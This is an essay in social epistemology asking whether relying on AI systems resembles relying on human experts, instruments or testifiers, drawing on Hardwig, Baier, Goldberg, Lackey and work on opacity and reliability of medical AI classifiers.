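# Epistemic dependence on human experts as a model for relying on AI

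## How people know things they cannot check

Epistemic dependence means having good reason to believe something because someone or something else has the evidence for it that one lacks. A patient depends in this way on a cardiologist for a diagnosis, and the cardiologist depends on physicists for an account of how the scanner works. Philosophers have argued since at least the eighteenth century about when to take another person's word, but the dependence of laypeople on experts, and of experts on each other, became a separate subject mainly in the 1980s.

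AI systems now answer questions about medicine, law and mathematics for people who cannot check the answers, and philosophers disagree about what kind of dependence this is. Some treat an AI system as an instrument whose output is evidence, like a thermometer's reading. Others hold that it can testify, or be an authority without being a person, and some think that neither the instrument nor the human expert is a good model for it. All of them use ideas that philosophers first developed for other cases, mostly human ones.

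### Hardwig's argument about experts

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, starts by listing some of his own beliefs, including that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding, and that his irregular heartbeat is a premature ventricular contraction. He does not have the evidence for any of these. He can imagine getting it for any one of them, but not for all, because there is too much of it and much of it makes sense only after long training. So either most of what he believes is irrational, or a person can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence for it.

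Suppose an expert has evidence for a proposition and a layperson does not, but the layperson has good reason to believe that the expert has good reason to believe it. Hardwig thinks the layperson then has good reason to believe the proposition too. The layperson has evidence that the expert has carried out the inquiry the proposition calls for, but no evidence for the proposition itself.

He offers two arguments for drawing the line there. First, the case for p gets no stronger when A finds out about B, because B's measurements support p to the same degree however many people have heard of them. Second, a chain of people who each believe p on someone else's word must end in somebody who has the evidence, because nobody can establish p by finding out who believes it. A footnote adds the case of two experts who disagree. If A believes p only because of B, and a rival expert has evidence against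 p, only B's reasons can offset the rival's, not A's.

Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects this "no-evidence thesis" and holds that one can keep the point about interdependence without it. The objection is plausible because, on an ordinary understanding, anything that makes p more likely to be true is evidence for p, and the sincere word of a competent cardiologist surely makes a diagnosis more likely. Hardwig partly concedes this. He allows that the dispute depends on how evidence is defined, and says that most of his conclusions need only a weaker claim, that A's reasons depend logically on B's. The disagreement matters for machines because, if an expert's word is simply evidence, valuable because it reliably correlates with the truth, then we already rely on experts somewhat as we rely on gauges.

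A may not have done the inquiry and may lack the talent ever to do it. A may also be unable to judge, or even understand, the evidence that B collected. Hardwig can follow a study of how mass media affect voters but cannot assess its methods. He believes that relativity physics is correct but cannot read the books that support it, and after struggling with freshman calculus, he doubts that any amount of effort would enable him to. He still considers these beliefs rational. People in a complex culture have collectively learned far more than any one of them could, so if belief without evidence were irrational, each person would become less rational as the culture learned more, which he considers absurd.

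### Why A should defer

A layperson can avoid depending on a particular expert by studying the subject, but anyone who tried to avoid depending on experts altogether would end up with crude and untested beliefs. Kant made "think for oneself" a basic rule for avoiding error, and Hardwig, who believes that most theories of knowledge take the rule for granted, calls it a romantic ideal. Checking on an expert also helps less than it seems to. A patient who asks other doctors about a cardiologist may gain good reason to believe that they have good reason to believe that the cardiologist has good reason to believe a claim, but the patient still depends on experts.

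A may also raise an objection, even a devastating one. But only people with B's training can tell whether it is devastating, so A has to let them judge it and accept their judgment even if the objection still seems good. Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself.

He makes one large exception, which is that a layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues or giving in to pressure from them. Such complaints matter a great deal for a layperson, who cannot test the expert's argument. They matter less among peers, who can test it themselves and will find out a biased colleague.

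Hardwig's account leaves gaps, some of which he points out himself. When experts disagree, a layperson has no method for choosing between them and should suspend judgement or, if that is impossible, admit that the choice has no rational basis. Hardwig calls the practical problem of identifying the real experts excruciating and sets it aside (Alvin Goldman later took it up as the novice–expert problem). Hardwig defines an expert as someone who has conducted a sustained and systematic inquiry into the question. The definition does not require experts to be right, because people often cannot tell who is right, though they can often tell who has conducted such an inquiry. A cardiologist fits this definition well, but it is much less clear what would count as an AI system having conducted such an inquiry.

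### The paper with 99 authors

All of this concerns reasonable belief, and knowledge is a harder case. Suppose a leading physicist correctly tells A that a quark is a fundamental particle. A has checked the physicist's credentials but has no idea what a quark is. It sounds very odd to say that A knows something A does not understand.

Hardwig does not try to settle this by intuition. He looks at how physicists work, and his example is a 1983 article in *Physical Review Letters*, "Charm Photoproduction Cross Section at 20 GeV", which runs to three and a half pages and lists 99 authors. The team fired a beam of high-energy photons into a bubble chamber at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, in order to produce and measure a short-lived class of particles that physicists call charmed. One of the 99, William Bugg, explained to Hardwig what this had involved:

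- The experiment belonged to a series that cost perhaps $10 million.
- Making the equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years.
- About 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data.
- Five groups in different regions analysed the data. They looked through millions of pictures and made measurements on 300,000 interesting events, from which they isolated 47 charm events.
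- The West Coast group, which handled about a third of the data, had 40 physicists and technicians and spent about 60 person-years on it.

No one person could have done this work, and according to Bugg, no single university or national laboratory could have either. Many of the authors would not know how the team arrived at a given number in the article. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have made the revisions to theory that the result might require. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the equipment. A few people drafted the article, and the team then met to argue over the draft, but Hardwig denies that the drafters understood the whole. The case was not unusual. Of the 42 articles on elementary particles and fields that the journal published in three months of 1983, five had a single author.

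Without the physics, the structure looks like this:

- Physicist 1 knows that m.
- Physicist 2 knows that n.
- Physicist 3 knows that Physicist 1 knows that m, and knows that if m is true, o is true.
- Physicist 4 knows that Physicist 2 knows that n and that Physicist 3 knows that o, and knows that n and o together imply p.
- Physicist 5 knows that Physicist 4 knows that p.

Suppose there is no other way to find out whether p. Which of the five physicists knows it? Physicist 4 is the best placed, but has only one colleague's word for n and another's for o.

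One could reply that nobody knows p, and that most of modern science is therefore not knowledge. Hardwig mentions this option but finds it very unattractive. He leaves the reader with two others. The first is that Physicists 4 and 5 know p vicariously, without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding what they know. This gives up a very old idea of what knowing requires. The second keeps that idea but holds that the five physicists know p only as a group. Physicist 5 may then say "we know that p" but not "I know that p". Hardwig suspects that readers will find communal knowledge easier to accept, although it conflicts with the view that knowledge belongs to individuals.

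The choice matters for AI systems, which he had no reason to consider in 1985. Someone who accepts vicarious knowledge has to ask whether an AI system knows anything that a user could come to know through it, while someone who accepts communal knowledge has to ask whether the system can be one of the "we" who know.

### Competence is not enough

Hardwig returned to the subject in 1991, as Rolin describes in *Trust in Science* (2020), and named the step from B's reasons to A's the principle of testimony. Under this principle, if A has good grounds for thinking that B's belief in p is well founded, those grounds also entitle A to believe p. Hardwig argued that whether A can rationally think this about B depends on B's character. B must know the field, but must also be honest about believing p and about having good reasons for it, be conscientious, and be able to judge the limits of their own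 knowledge. Even competence depends partly on character, since mastering a field and keeping up with it takes discipline and persistence.

A rival answer appeals to incentives. If universities and journals catch fraud and punish it severely, A can assume that B is purely self-interested and still believe what B reports. Hardwig thought that better institutions could reduce the need for good character but never remove it: "There are no 'people-proof' institutions." Rolin reports two further arguments on his side. Karen Frost-Arnold objects that the incentive account assumes that someone always detects misconduct and punishes it effectively, whereas peer reviewers do not audit every stage of a study, and editors and administrators can enforce discipline only locally. Torsten Wilholt argues that accepting a hypothesis means deciding how much risk of error is tolerable. That depends on how bad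 the consequences of an error would be, which is a moral question, so anyone who believes a scientist is relying on the scientist's answer to that question.

Rolin concludes that the two accounts supplement each other, and the evidence on how scientists behave seems to support her. Susann Wagenknecht, who studied research groups, found that scientists rarely believe a colleague on personal trust alone. They also ask questions, compare the answers with what they already know, and rely on the practices and institutions of science.

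A more awkward problem is that the principle hardly involves trust. In *Believing on Trust*, Kappel (2014) points out that the version for knowledge (if A knows that B knows p, then A knows p) follows from two assumptions that most philosophers already accept. The first is that nobody can know a falsehood, so "B knows p" implies p. The second is that a person who knows one thing, and knows that it implies another, also knows the other. So if A knows that B knows p, A can validly infer p without relying on trust.

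On Kappel's reading, trust matters in the more common case where A does not have enough evidence that B did the job properly, as is normal in a large collaboration. He proposes that trust here is a disposition to believe what a source passes on without inferring it from premises about the source. Such trust can produce knowledge, he argues, as long as the person who trusts discriminates between sources and responds to signs of trouble. This is a thin sense of the word, since the source could be a person, an institution or some other channel of information, and no one has to answer for a mistake.

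### Trust and reliance

A more demanding sense of trust comes from moral philosophy. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Baier distinguishes trusting people, which means depending on their good will, from merely relying on them, which can mean depending on their habits, fear or self-interest. Her example is Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been late and annoyed, but they would have had no complaint against him. Similarly, after somebody has poisoned food in the local shop, customers who have stopped trusting the shop may still rely on it because they have no choice, and they may count on the new security guards or the owner's concern for profits.

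The difference shows when things go wrong. People who trust, Baier writes, can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* argues, with reason, that later writers mostly forgot about being let down and treat every breach of trust as a betrayal. A friend who forgets to return a book has let someone down, but "betrayal" is too strong a word for that.

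On Baier's analysis, A trusts B with something that A values, and B usually has some discretion in looking after it. Experts have a lot of this discretion, since they decide how many checks to run before they speak and when to admit that they do not know.

To rely on a person or thing is to act or believe on the expectation that it will perform. Trust is reliance on an agent whom one can hold responsible, so its failure can be a betrayal and not only a disappointment. Responsibility is not quite the same criterion as Baier's good will, since a surgeon who dislikes a patient still has to answer for the operation. A clock has neither responsibility nor good will. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* reports substantial disagreement about what trust is. Some philosophers use the word so broadly that a person can trust the ground underfoot. In that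 sense people can trust a pocket calculator or an AI system, so a claim that AI deserves trust, or that nobody can trust it, is unclear until one knows which sense the speaker intends.

### Two theories of testimony

Most of what A gets from B is testimony. Testimony is telling someone that something is so and offering the telling as a reason to believe it. A testifier is whoever does this and must answer for it if asked. The main dispute, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, is over what hearers need before they may believe what they are told.

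Reductionists, whose view goes back at least to David Hume, hold that to be justified in believing a speaker, a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, that these reasons must not rest on testimony, and that the hearer must have no unanswered reason for doubt. They are called reductionists because they think justification from testimony reduces to justification from perception, memory and inference. The hearer perceives that someone has spoken, remembers how such reports turned out before, and infers that this one is probably true.

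On the global version of the theory, the hearer needs reasons to think that testimony in general is reliable. Such reasons are hard to get, because checking Alice's word means asking Bill, checking Bill's means asking Carly, and nobody has time to confirm the facts of history and medicine in person. Testimony also has no single level of reliability, since people speak more reliably about their own taste in music than about politics. The local version requires only reasons to believe this speaker, on this subject, on this occasion. It avoids those difficulties but has trouble with cases where the hearer knows little about the speaker's reliability. A three-year-old has no independent record of their parents' accuracy, yet seems justified in believing them. A traveller who asks a stranger the way to the hotel also seems justified in believing the answer, despite knowing almost nothing about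 the stranger.

Non-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, say that a hearer may believe what they are told unless there is reason to doubt it. A persistent objection is that this permits gullibility. In one of Jennifer Lackey's examples, a person sees aliens drop a notebook, written in what appears to be English, which reports that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The person has no reason to believe or doubt the report, yet believing it seems foolish. One compromise requires positive reasons from adults but not from small children. Another requires only modest reasons from the hearer, provided that the speaker is in fact reliable.

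The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Hardwig among the non-reductionists, even though his formula begins with A's having good reasons. This is probably because he lets those reasons come from other experts, as when the patient asks around about the cardiologist, and a reductionist cannot allow reasons that ultimately rest on testimony. The dispute matters in practice for a new kind of source such as an AI system. A local reductionist will want to see a record of the system's performance before believing its output. A non-reductionist might not, but Reid's case for believing testimony by default rests on natural human dispositions to tell the truth and to believe others, so anyone who extends that default to a machine needs another ground for it.

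### Opacity

Hardwig's chains always end with somebody who has the evidence, but it is not obvious that a chain involving an AI system built on a neural network does.

A neural network is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for multiplying and adding. A scan or a sentence goes in as a string of numbers, which the procedure combines with the weights in one layer after another. The final numbers encode the answer. The weights come from training, not from a programmer's choices. The makers start with random weights, run a batch of examples through the network and measure how far the outputs are from the ones they wanted. A program then calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes all the changes at once and goes on to the next batch. After a very large number of rounds, the network performs the task well.

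The makers of an AI model know its training procedure and data and can print out every weight, but they generally cannot say why those weights give a particular answer. Programmers write each rule in an ordinary program for a reason, but no one wrote a rule telling a trained network that a certain sort of shadow on a scan means a tumour. If anything in the network corresponds to such a rule, it is spread over a huge number of weights that also serve other purposes. Researchers can work out some of what a network is doing by experiment, but so far only part of it. A chatbot will explain its answer on request, but the same weights generate that explanation, and it need not match the calculation that produced the answer.

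The philosophical vocabulary for this predates current AI systems. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) discusses computer simulations, which involve far more steps than anyone could follow. He calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all the elements of the process that bear on whether its result is justified. The process is essentially epistemically opaque if the person, given their nature, could never know them all. A student who cannot follow a proof can overcome that opacity by studying, but no amount of study would enable a human to work through many billions of multiplications.

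Whether neural networks are essentially opaque depends on which elements one considers relevant. If every multiplication counts, they are opaque, but so is any long calculation by a conventional program, and few people worry about those. If what counts is the pattern that explains why the answers tend to be right, the opacity may be due to present methods rather than human nature. Philosophers of simulation have had a similar debate. Some hold that better software construction would remove the opacity, while *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* treats it as a matter of degree. The cautious view is that no one can fully grasp a large network step by step, and that it is still unclear how much of a useful explanation people can recover.

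Even on the hopeful view, relying on AI differs from relying on the 99 physicists. None of them understood the whole experiment, but for each number in the article, someone on the team presumably knew where it came from and could have defended it to a colleague. There may be no such person for a given output of a neural network, even at the company that built it.

Which of these relations holds when a person believes an AI system's output? The person might depend on the machine as A depends on B. They might be accepting its testimony, or only relying on it as Kant's neighbours relied on his habits. Or they might be depending, through the machine, on the people who built and tested it.

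## The view that AI is an instrument to be relied on, not trusted

A nurse relies on a thermometer without thinking that it vouches for its readings or is to blame when one is wrong. On the instrument view, an AI system is the same kind of thing. Its output is evidence to the extent that the system is reliable, and people are responsible for that output. The view is appealingly simple because it can explain how someone learns from an AI system without attributing beliefs, intentions or a character to the system.

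### What the user of an instrument depends on

Much of the philosophical groundwork for this view comes from Goldberg (2012), in *Epistemic extendedness, testimony, and the epistemology of instrument-based belief*. He argues that when A believes B's report, an assessment of A's belief must include how B arrived at the report. If B was guessing, A's belief is worse, however carefully A listened. He denies that the assessment of a belief formed by looking at a clock extends to the clock in the same way. Freiman (2023) reports in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* that Goldberg considers only epistemic agents open to "full-blooded normative assessment", which rules out criticizing a slow clock as careless.

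Someone who relies on a clock still depends on other people. In *Epistemically engineered environments* (2017), Goldberg argues that relying on instruments is also a form of epistemic dependence, which he explains through social practices. Most people have never tested their thermometer and couldn't say how it works. But they know that manufacturers make thermometers for people like them to read, under norms that require the readings to be intelligible and accurate, and that people mostly follow the norms of an established practice. This gives them reason to believe the reading. They may also expect the makers to tell them about any change that affects how they should use the thermometer.

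Suppose a nurse's thermometer shows 37 degrees when the patient has a fever of 39. On Goldberg's analysis, whether the nurse was justified in believing the reading depends on whether the error reflects a failure by the designers or manufacturers to do something the nurse was entitled to expect. If the factory skipped the calibration, the nurse's belief is unjustified even though the nurse did nothing wrong. If the cause was a freak event that no one had a duty to prevent, the belief may be justified, though false. Goldberg extends this to Bertrand Russell's example of a person who looks at a stopped clock just when it happens to show the right time. Philosophers usually say that this person has a justified true belief but not knowledge, because the belief is true by luck. Goldberg replies that if people are entitled to expect someone to keep the clock going, the belief may not even be justified.

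The account transfers fairly easily to a neural network that detects tumours in scans. Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, describes how such tools reach hospitals. Computer scientists usually lead the development and validation, while clinicians contribute mainly by labelling images and evaluating results. Other clinicians then adopt the tool without full access to the training data or systematic knowledge of where it fails. Žliobaitė counts this as epistemic dependence in Hardwig's sense, with the clinicians depending on the toolmakers. How much a clinician is entitled to expect of the toolmakers is still unsettled. Makers and users of thermometers have had a very long time to work that out, but the practices for AI are new.

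### Why reliance is not enough for trust

*Limits of Trust in Medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) compares two people who rely on someone. Stan, a thief, has watched Jane leave her house at nine every Monday for a month, and his burglary depends on her doing it again. Brendan has a chronic illness and relies on Dr Smith, who has looked after him for 15 years, to relieve his pain. Only Brendan trusts the person he relies on. Stan relies on Jane's routine much as Kant's neighbours relied on his regular walks to tell the time, although Stan means harm.

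Philosophers disagree about what Brendan's attitude has that Stan's lacks, and Hatherley argues that AI cannot be trusted on any of the familiar accounts. Russell Hardin thinks we trust people when we believe they have taken on our interests because those interests are ours. He said that he would not trust a "fully programmed automaton", even one programmed to serve him. For Baier and Karen Jones, the missing element is goodwill. An AI system has no motives, so it satisfies neither account. On a third account, trusting people places them under an obligation, because it means thinking that they ought to do something, not only that they will. But if an AI system misses a tumour and the patient dies, it would be a mistake to blame the software. People would blame the designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital.

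Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, makes a similar argument against the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, whose 2019 guidelines asked that both the technology and its makers be trustworthy. He accepts that people can be confident in an AI system, think it competent and be vulnerable to its mistakes. Some theorists, holding what Ryan labels the rational account, would call that trust, but he thinks it is only reliance. One of his examples is a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his behaviour and plan around it. If he stopped treating them well, he would disappoint them but could not betray them, because they never trusted him.

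Ryan also has a practical argument, which seems to me the more persuasive of the two. 

Andreas Matthias argued that the makers of a system that learns cannot fairly be blamed for what it does, because they do not control it. Ryan answers that if a self-driving car crashes because of a fault in its decision system, the company that made it cannot escape responsibility by citing the car's independence. Companies that sell products have always had to answer for harm they did not intend, and calling a product trustworthy makes it easier for them to avoid doing so. This argument applies even if the reader does not care how philosophers use the word "trust".

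Critics have mostly replied by offering a different account of trust. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020), in *Trust does not need to be human*, propose that trusting a medical AI means relying on it with little monitoring or control. A doctor who has stopped double-checking a tumour classifier trusts it in this sense. Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, likewise objects that medical AI can be trusted under at least one existing account of trust. Reliance with little monitoring is trust only in a thin sense, since nobody has to answer for the result, though it is still well worth knowing how closely users monitor a system.

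In *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) defend a view that is harder to dismiss because it distinguishes reliability from trustworthiness. They hold that being trustworthy means being disposed to fulfil one's obligations, and that an AI system's obligations come from its functions. *Beyond the algorithm* (2026) explains that these functions come from the designers' intentions and from a history of successful performance. On this view, goodwill adds to trustworthiness but is not necessary for it. The difficulty is that an obligation based on function gives a standard for judging the system's performance without giving us anyone to hold responsible. A heart ought to pump blood, for example, but a heart that stops has not wronged anyone.

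Hatherley is more concerned about the consequences of relying on AI than the comparison with instruments might suggest. If AI remains a tool like the stethoscope, patients can still trust the doctor who interprets the results. But if AI comes to outperform doctors, doctors may have a duty to defer to it, and patients will then rely for the decisive judgment on something they cannot trust.

### Language models as measuring devices

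Freiman thinks the instrument model fails for chatbots because they produce sentences, which stethoscopes and thermometers do not. A fuel gauge's needle moves because of the fuel in the tank, and philosophers who write about such devices ask whether the gauge is reliable and whether the driver has read it properly. They say little about the content of sentences. Mallory (2025), in *Large Language models are stochastic measuring devices*, nevertheless classifies chatbots as instruments.

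A language model's output is usually stochastic, meaning that chance plays a part in it. The model calculates a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. A program then usually picks one at random, in line with those probabilities, and the process repeats, so the same question can produce different answers. If the model is a measuring device, each answer is one noisy reading, and a user who wants to know what the device indicates should take several.

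It is less clear what an AI's answers measure than what a fuel gauge measures. They may measure the text the AI was trained on. In that case, "this drug is safe in pregnancy" mainly measures what people tend to write, and concluding anything about the drug requires assuming that those people were mostly right. The answers may instead measure the safety of the drug itself, but then someone has to show that they vary with the safety of drugs as a gauge's needle varies with the fuel. Taking more readings solves neither problem, because a gauge with a bent needle gives the same wrong figure every time. The comparison with a gauge does help with an answer that contains the words "I am certain". Those words are part of the output, so a user has to find out how often answers containing them are right.

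Žliobaitė also treats AI systems as measuring instruments, but distinguishes them from classical ones. The maker of a classical instrument specifies in advance how its readings relate to the quantity being measured, and can justify that relation from physics. A learned instrument, whether it handles scans or sentences, gets that relation from its training data and its makers' modelling choices, so two systems can measure the same quantity in systematically different ways. Techniques for explaining single outputs do not necessarily show whether the measurement is valid. This changes Goldberg's picture somewhat, because the user of a thermometer depends on designers who know why it works, while the user of a neural network has to depend much more on the people who tested it.

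### Four grounds for calling an opaque process reliable

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) explain what those tests would have to show for computer simulations. Simulations are opaque in Humphreys's sense, and Durán and Formanek doubt that better programming would make them transparent, because good programming practice hides detail. If scientists had to survey every step to justify a belief, they could not justifiably believe the results of most simulations. Mathematicians once faced a similar problem. They cannot check a statement about all the natural numbers case by case, so they use general methods such as mathematical induction, and then have to say what justifies the methods.

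Durán and Formanek's solution is computational reliabilism, a version of process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs. Buijsman and Durán (2024) explain in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* that anyone who believes something because a reliable simulation produced it is justified in believing it, without having to follow the steps. Nobody can establish that the simulation is reliable by looking inside it, so the evidence has to come from outside, and Durán and Formanek name four sources. They say that much of the account extends to other uses of computers if suitable methods are in place, and the tumour classifier is a fair test of that claim.

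Verification asks whether a program carries out the calculation its makers intended, and validation compares the results with the world. Engineers who simulate the airflow over a wing can verify that the code solves their equations and then validate it in a wind tunnel. The classifier's developers can verify the training program and the software that feeds in the scans, but no document specifies what the weights should be. They therefore have to rely mostly on validation, which means running the classifier on scans kept out of training, from patients whose diagnosis a biopsy has settled. Such evidence can be scarce. Hatherley cites a 2019 review of studies that compared deep learning with clinicians. Its search returned 31,587 articles, and only 14 compared the two on the same test data.

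In robustness analysis, modellers change the assumptions of a simulation to see whether the result survives. Testers can similarly check the classifier by altering the brightness of the scans, switching to another make of scanner or retraining the network from different starting weights. Buijsman and Durán show why this matters with examples of networks that failed when their inputs changed. Image classifiers have failed on familiar objects in unusual positions, and changing a few pixels can switch a classifier's label from "panda" to "gibbon". A network that predicted parameters for climate models lost its accuracy when the sea surface warmed by more than 4 degrees, beyond anything in its training data. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, largely avoids this problem because the library of known single-domain structures is almost complete. Robustness tests can find such weaknesses,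 but testers try only the variations they think of, and the network may depend on something nobody would think of.

Hospitals have more reason to rely on a classifier that many of them have used for years than on one that has only done well in tests, as long as somebody recorded the failures. Hospitals may learn of a missed tumour long after the scan, or never. Alex John London, who thinks that medicine can tolerate opacity, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and still do not fully know why lithium stabilises mood. Alvarado (2023), in *AI as an Epistemic Technology*, replies that what is acceptable depends on who is talking to whom. A doctor who consults a radiologist would not accept an opaque association as readily as a patient might accept a prescription. Aspirin also remains the same substance, whereas a developer can replace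 the classifier's weights overnight, and the old record may then be weak evidence of how the new version will perform.

Radiologists choose and label the training images, notice when a result makes no anatomical sense, and know which kinds of patient the test set left out. As the classifier improves, radiologists become less useful for checking it. Once it makes fewer mistakes than they do, a disagreement no longer shows which is wrong. Agreement can also mislead if radiologists supplied the labels, because the classifier was trained to agree with them.

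Buijsman and Durán concede that the theory includes no method for combining the four grounds or for determining the range of cases in which a model is reliable. A hospital whose classifier did very well in validation but badly in robustness tests would have to use its own judgement. They also report a stricter view from John Symons and Ramón Alvarado, who require established theoretical principles as well as empirical evidence and good engineering. A network that has learned only correlations between pixels and diagnoses would have trouble meeting that standard.

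### Whether the doctor knows

The gap about ranges of cases has large practical effects. Suppose the classifier detects 95% of tumours (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of healthy scans (its specificity), and a hospital uses it to screen 10,000 people, 1% of whom have a tumour.

| | Tumour | No tumour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Negative result | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
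| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The classifier is right about 9,500 of 10,000 people, but only 95 of its 590 positive results are correct, or about 16%. A doctor who concludes from a positive result that the patient has a tumour is therefore probably wrong, even though the process gives the right answer 95% of the time.

A reliabilist can reply that the relevant process is the narrower one of believing positive results in a screening programme, which is unreliable. This reply is sensible, but someone then has to decide how narrowly to describe the process, which epistemologists call the generality problem. A positive result should raise the doctor's estimate of the chance of a tumour from 1% to 16%, which is a reason for another test but a poor basis for a diagnosis. If half the patients had tumours, 95% of the same classifier's positive results would be correct. To match that figure in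 the screening programme, the classifier would have to identify about 99.95% of healthy scans as tumour-free.

None of this is due to opacity, since a blood test whose chemistry everyone understands would give the same figures. In *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) argue that opacity itself can prevent a user from gaining knowledge. They describe a doctor who uses an opaque AI system to predict a patient's risk of recurring breast cancer. He has evidence that the system functions reliably, and he forms a true belief. They argue that he still doesn't know, because he is lucky that his belief is true, given that AI systems sometimes malfunction, he can't check this output, and the stakes are high.

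Many philosophers accept a safety condition, on which a person knows something only if their belief could not easily have been false. Schmidt and colleagues apply a version called Safety* relative to the doctor's perspective. If "easily" depended only on the actual state of the system, a doctor with a well-functioning system could have a safe belief without being able to tell that it was safe. From the doctor's perspective, a malfunction that he cannot detect remains a real possibility.

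One objection is that the argument would rule out too much knowledge. A doctor usually cannot check a laboratory's result or a pathologist's reading either, and Hardwig's layperson can check almost nothing. A defender could answer that the pathologist can give reasons and may notice a mistake, and that a laboratory has staff who can trace a fault. This answer is much stronger for a doctor who can question the pathologist than for a patient who could not assess the reasons.

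Lotteries suggest that a system's output could "easily" have been false even if the system hardly ever fails. Someone who holds one ticket in a million has overwhelming evidence that it will lose, but most philosophers would say that this person does not know it will lose before the draw. A very good record may likewise make an error improbable without giving the doctor any means of ruling one out in this case.

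A defender of the instrument view could also accept the conclusion but deny that it seriously weakens the view. A doctor deciding on further treatment needs a well-founded estimate of the risk, and can have one without knowing whether the cancer will return. But the estimate has to be well founded for this patient, so it still matters in which range of cases the system is reliable. The argument also gives a reason not to restate an output as a flat fact.

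### Whether a good record is enough

In *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025), Robertson takes up a dispute between two philosophers. Baron claims that people can appropriately trust an AI system that nobody can explain if they have a sound inductive basis for doing so. Fan replies that such systems are not proper objects of trust because they are opaque. Robertson argues that Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows.

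If trust requires an agent who can be held responsible, neither a good record nor an explanation of how a system works is enough for trust. Physicists can explain a mercury thermometer completely, but it can no more betray anyone than a neural network can. Opacity therefore seems to be the wrong reason for refusing to trust an AI system in this sense.

In the thinner sense, the dispute is about whether past success without an explanation can justify reliance. Some philosophers of science deny that it can for deep learning, but doctors' experience with aspirin and lithium supports Baron's view that it can. The best argument on Fan's side is that a record supports predictions only about similar cases, and an explanation helps to show which cases are similar. Suppose the tumour classifier has learned to recognise the type of scanner that one hospital uses for its sickest patients. It could have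 an excellent record there and fail at the next hospital. An explanation of how it worked would reveal the problem in advance. So would a trial at the second hospital, but only if someone thought to run one before relying on the results.

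## The view that AI can testify

A patient who takes warfarin, which slows blood clotting, is prescribed an antibiotic and asks a chatbot whether it is safe to combine the two. The chatbot answers, "the drug interacts with warfarin". If a pharmacist had said this, philosophers would agree that it was testimony. Some think the chatbot's answer is testimony too, or close enough that theories of testimony apply to it. Whether they are right depends on what conditions a speaker must meet for their words to count as testimony, and philosophers already disagree about those conditions for human speakers.

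### Testimony as a guarantee

Moran (2005), in *Getting told and being believed*, distinguishes believing a speaker from believing a statement. The patient could believe the pharmacist's statement because pharmacists are usually right about such things, as a driver believes a fuel gauge. Believing the pharmacist means accepting the statement on the pharmacist's assurance, or "guarantee" (Moran's word, quoted by Goldberg). Moran argues that an assurance is a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence. One argument for this, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a fingerprint in a shop is evidence that someone was there whether or not they meant to leave it. An assurance can't be given by accident, and it supports a claim only because the speaker meant it to.

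Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, argues that a speaker who tells someone something is responsible, and not just causally, if the hearer gets into trouble by believing it. On his definition, a speaker tells a hearer something when the hearer recognises three intentions behind the assertion. The speaker intends the hearer to gain a reason to believe it, to recognise this intention, and to gain the reason directly through that recognition.

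The pharmacist meets these conditions, but the chatbot can meet them only if it has intentions, which most writers in this debate doubt. The company that built it may intend its answers to be useful in general, but nobody there intended this patient to believe this answer. On the assurance view, then, the chatbot's answer that the drug interacts with warfarin may be good evidence, but it is not testimony, even if the patient takes it for an assurance.

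Lackey and others have argued that the view has trouble with eavesdroppers. Suppose the pharmacist gives an assurance only to the first customer, but the next customer in the queue, who takes the same two drugs, overhears it. If both customers know the same things about the pharmacist and neither has any reason for doubt, it is hard to see why one would be better justified than the other in believing the pharmacist. A defender can reply that only the first customer is entitled to complain if the pharmacist is wrong. That may be so, but the right to complain depends on what the pharmacist owes each customer, not on how good their reasons for belief are.

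Another difficulty is that people lie, and they vouch for things they are in no position to vouch for. Faulkner (2021), in *The presumption of assurance*, asks why an assurance should then be a reason to believe anything. He answers that hearers trust what speakers tell them, and that this trust gives them a reason. But he thinks trust works the same way when a belief rests on evidence, so the pharmacist and the chatbot may differ less than Moran's contrast suggests.

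### Testimony as a reliable statement

Lackey describes a creationist teacher who has read the textbooks and teaches her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, though she does not believe it. The pupils seem to learn this from her, even though she cannot know what she does not believe. In another case, an eye doctor mistakenly warns a woman that her drops will make her eyesight unreliable for three hours. She ignores the warning, sees a badger in the car park and later tells a friend. The warning means she is not justified in trusting her eyesight, but the friend, who has not heard it, can still learn from her that there was a badger.

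Lackey concludes that for a hearer to learn from a statement, the statement must be reliable, but the speaker need not believe or know it. The hearer also needs some positive reason to accept it. If the chatbot's statements about drug interactions are reliable, and the patient has some reason to think so, the chatbot's lack of beliefs need not stop the patient from learning from them.

Lackey nevertheless denies that machines testify. *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (Freiman and Miller 2020) explains that she restricts testimony to persons, in a broad sense that includes some animals, because persons have intentions, desires and motives. Billy Wheeler asks why machines should be excluded if speakers need not believe or know what they say. He argues that a chatbot can't be excluded for lacking an intention to inform the hearer, because Lackey accepts that eavesdroppers can gain testimonial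 knowledge from speakers who did not intend to inform them.

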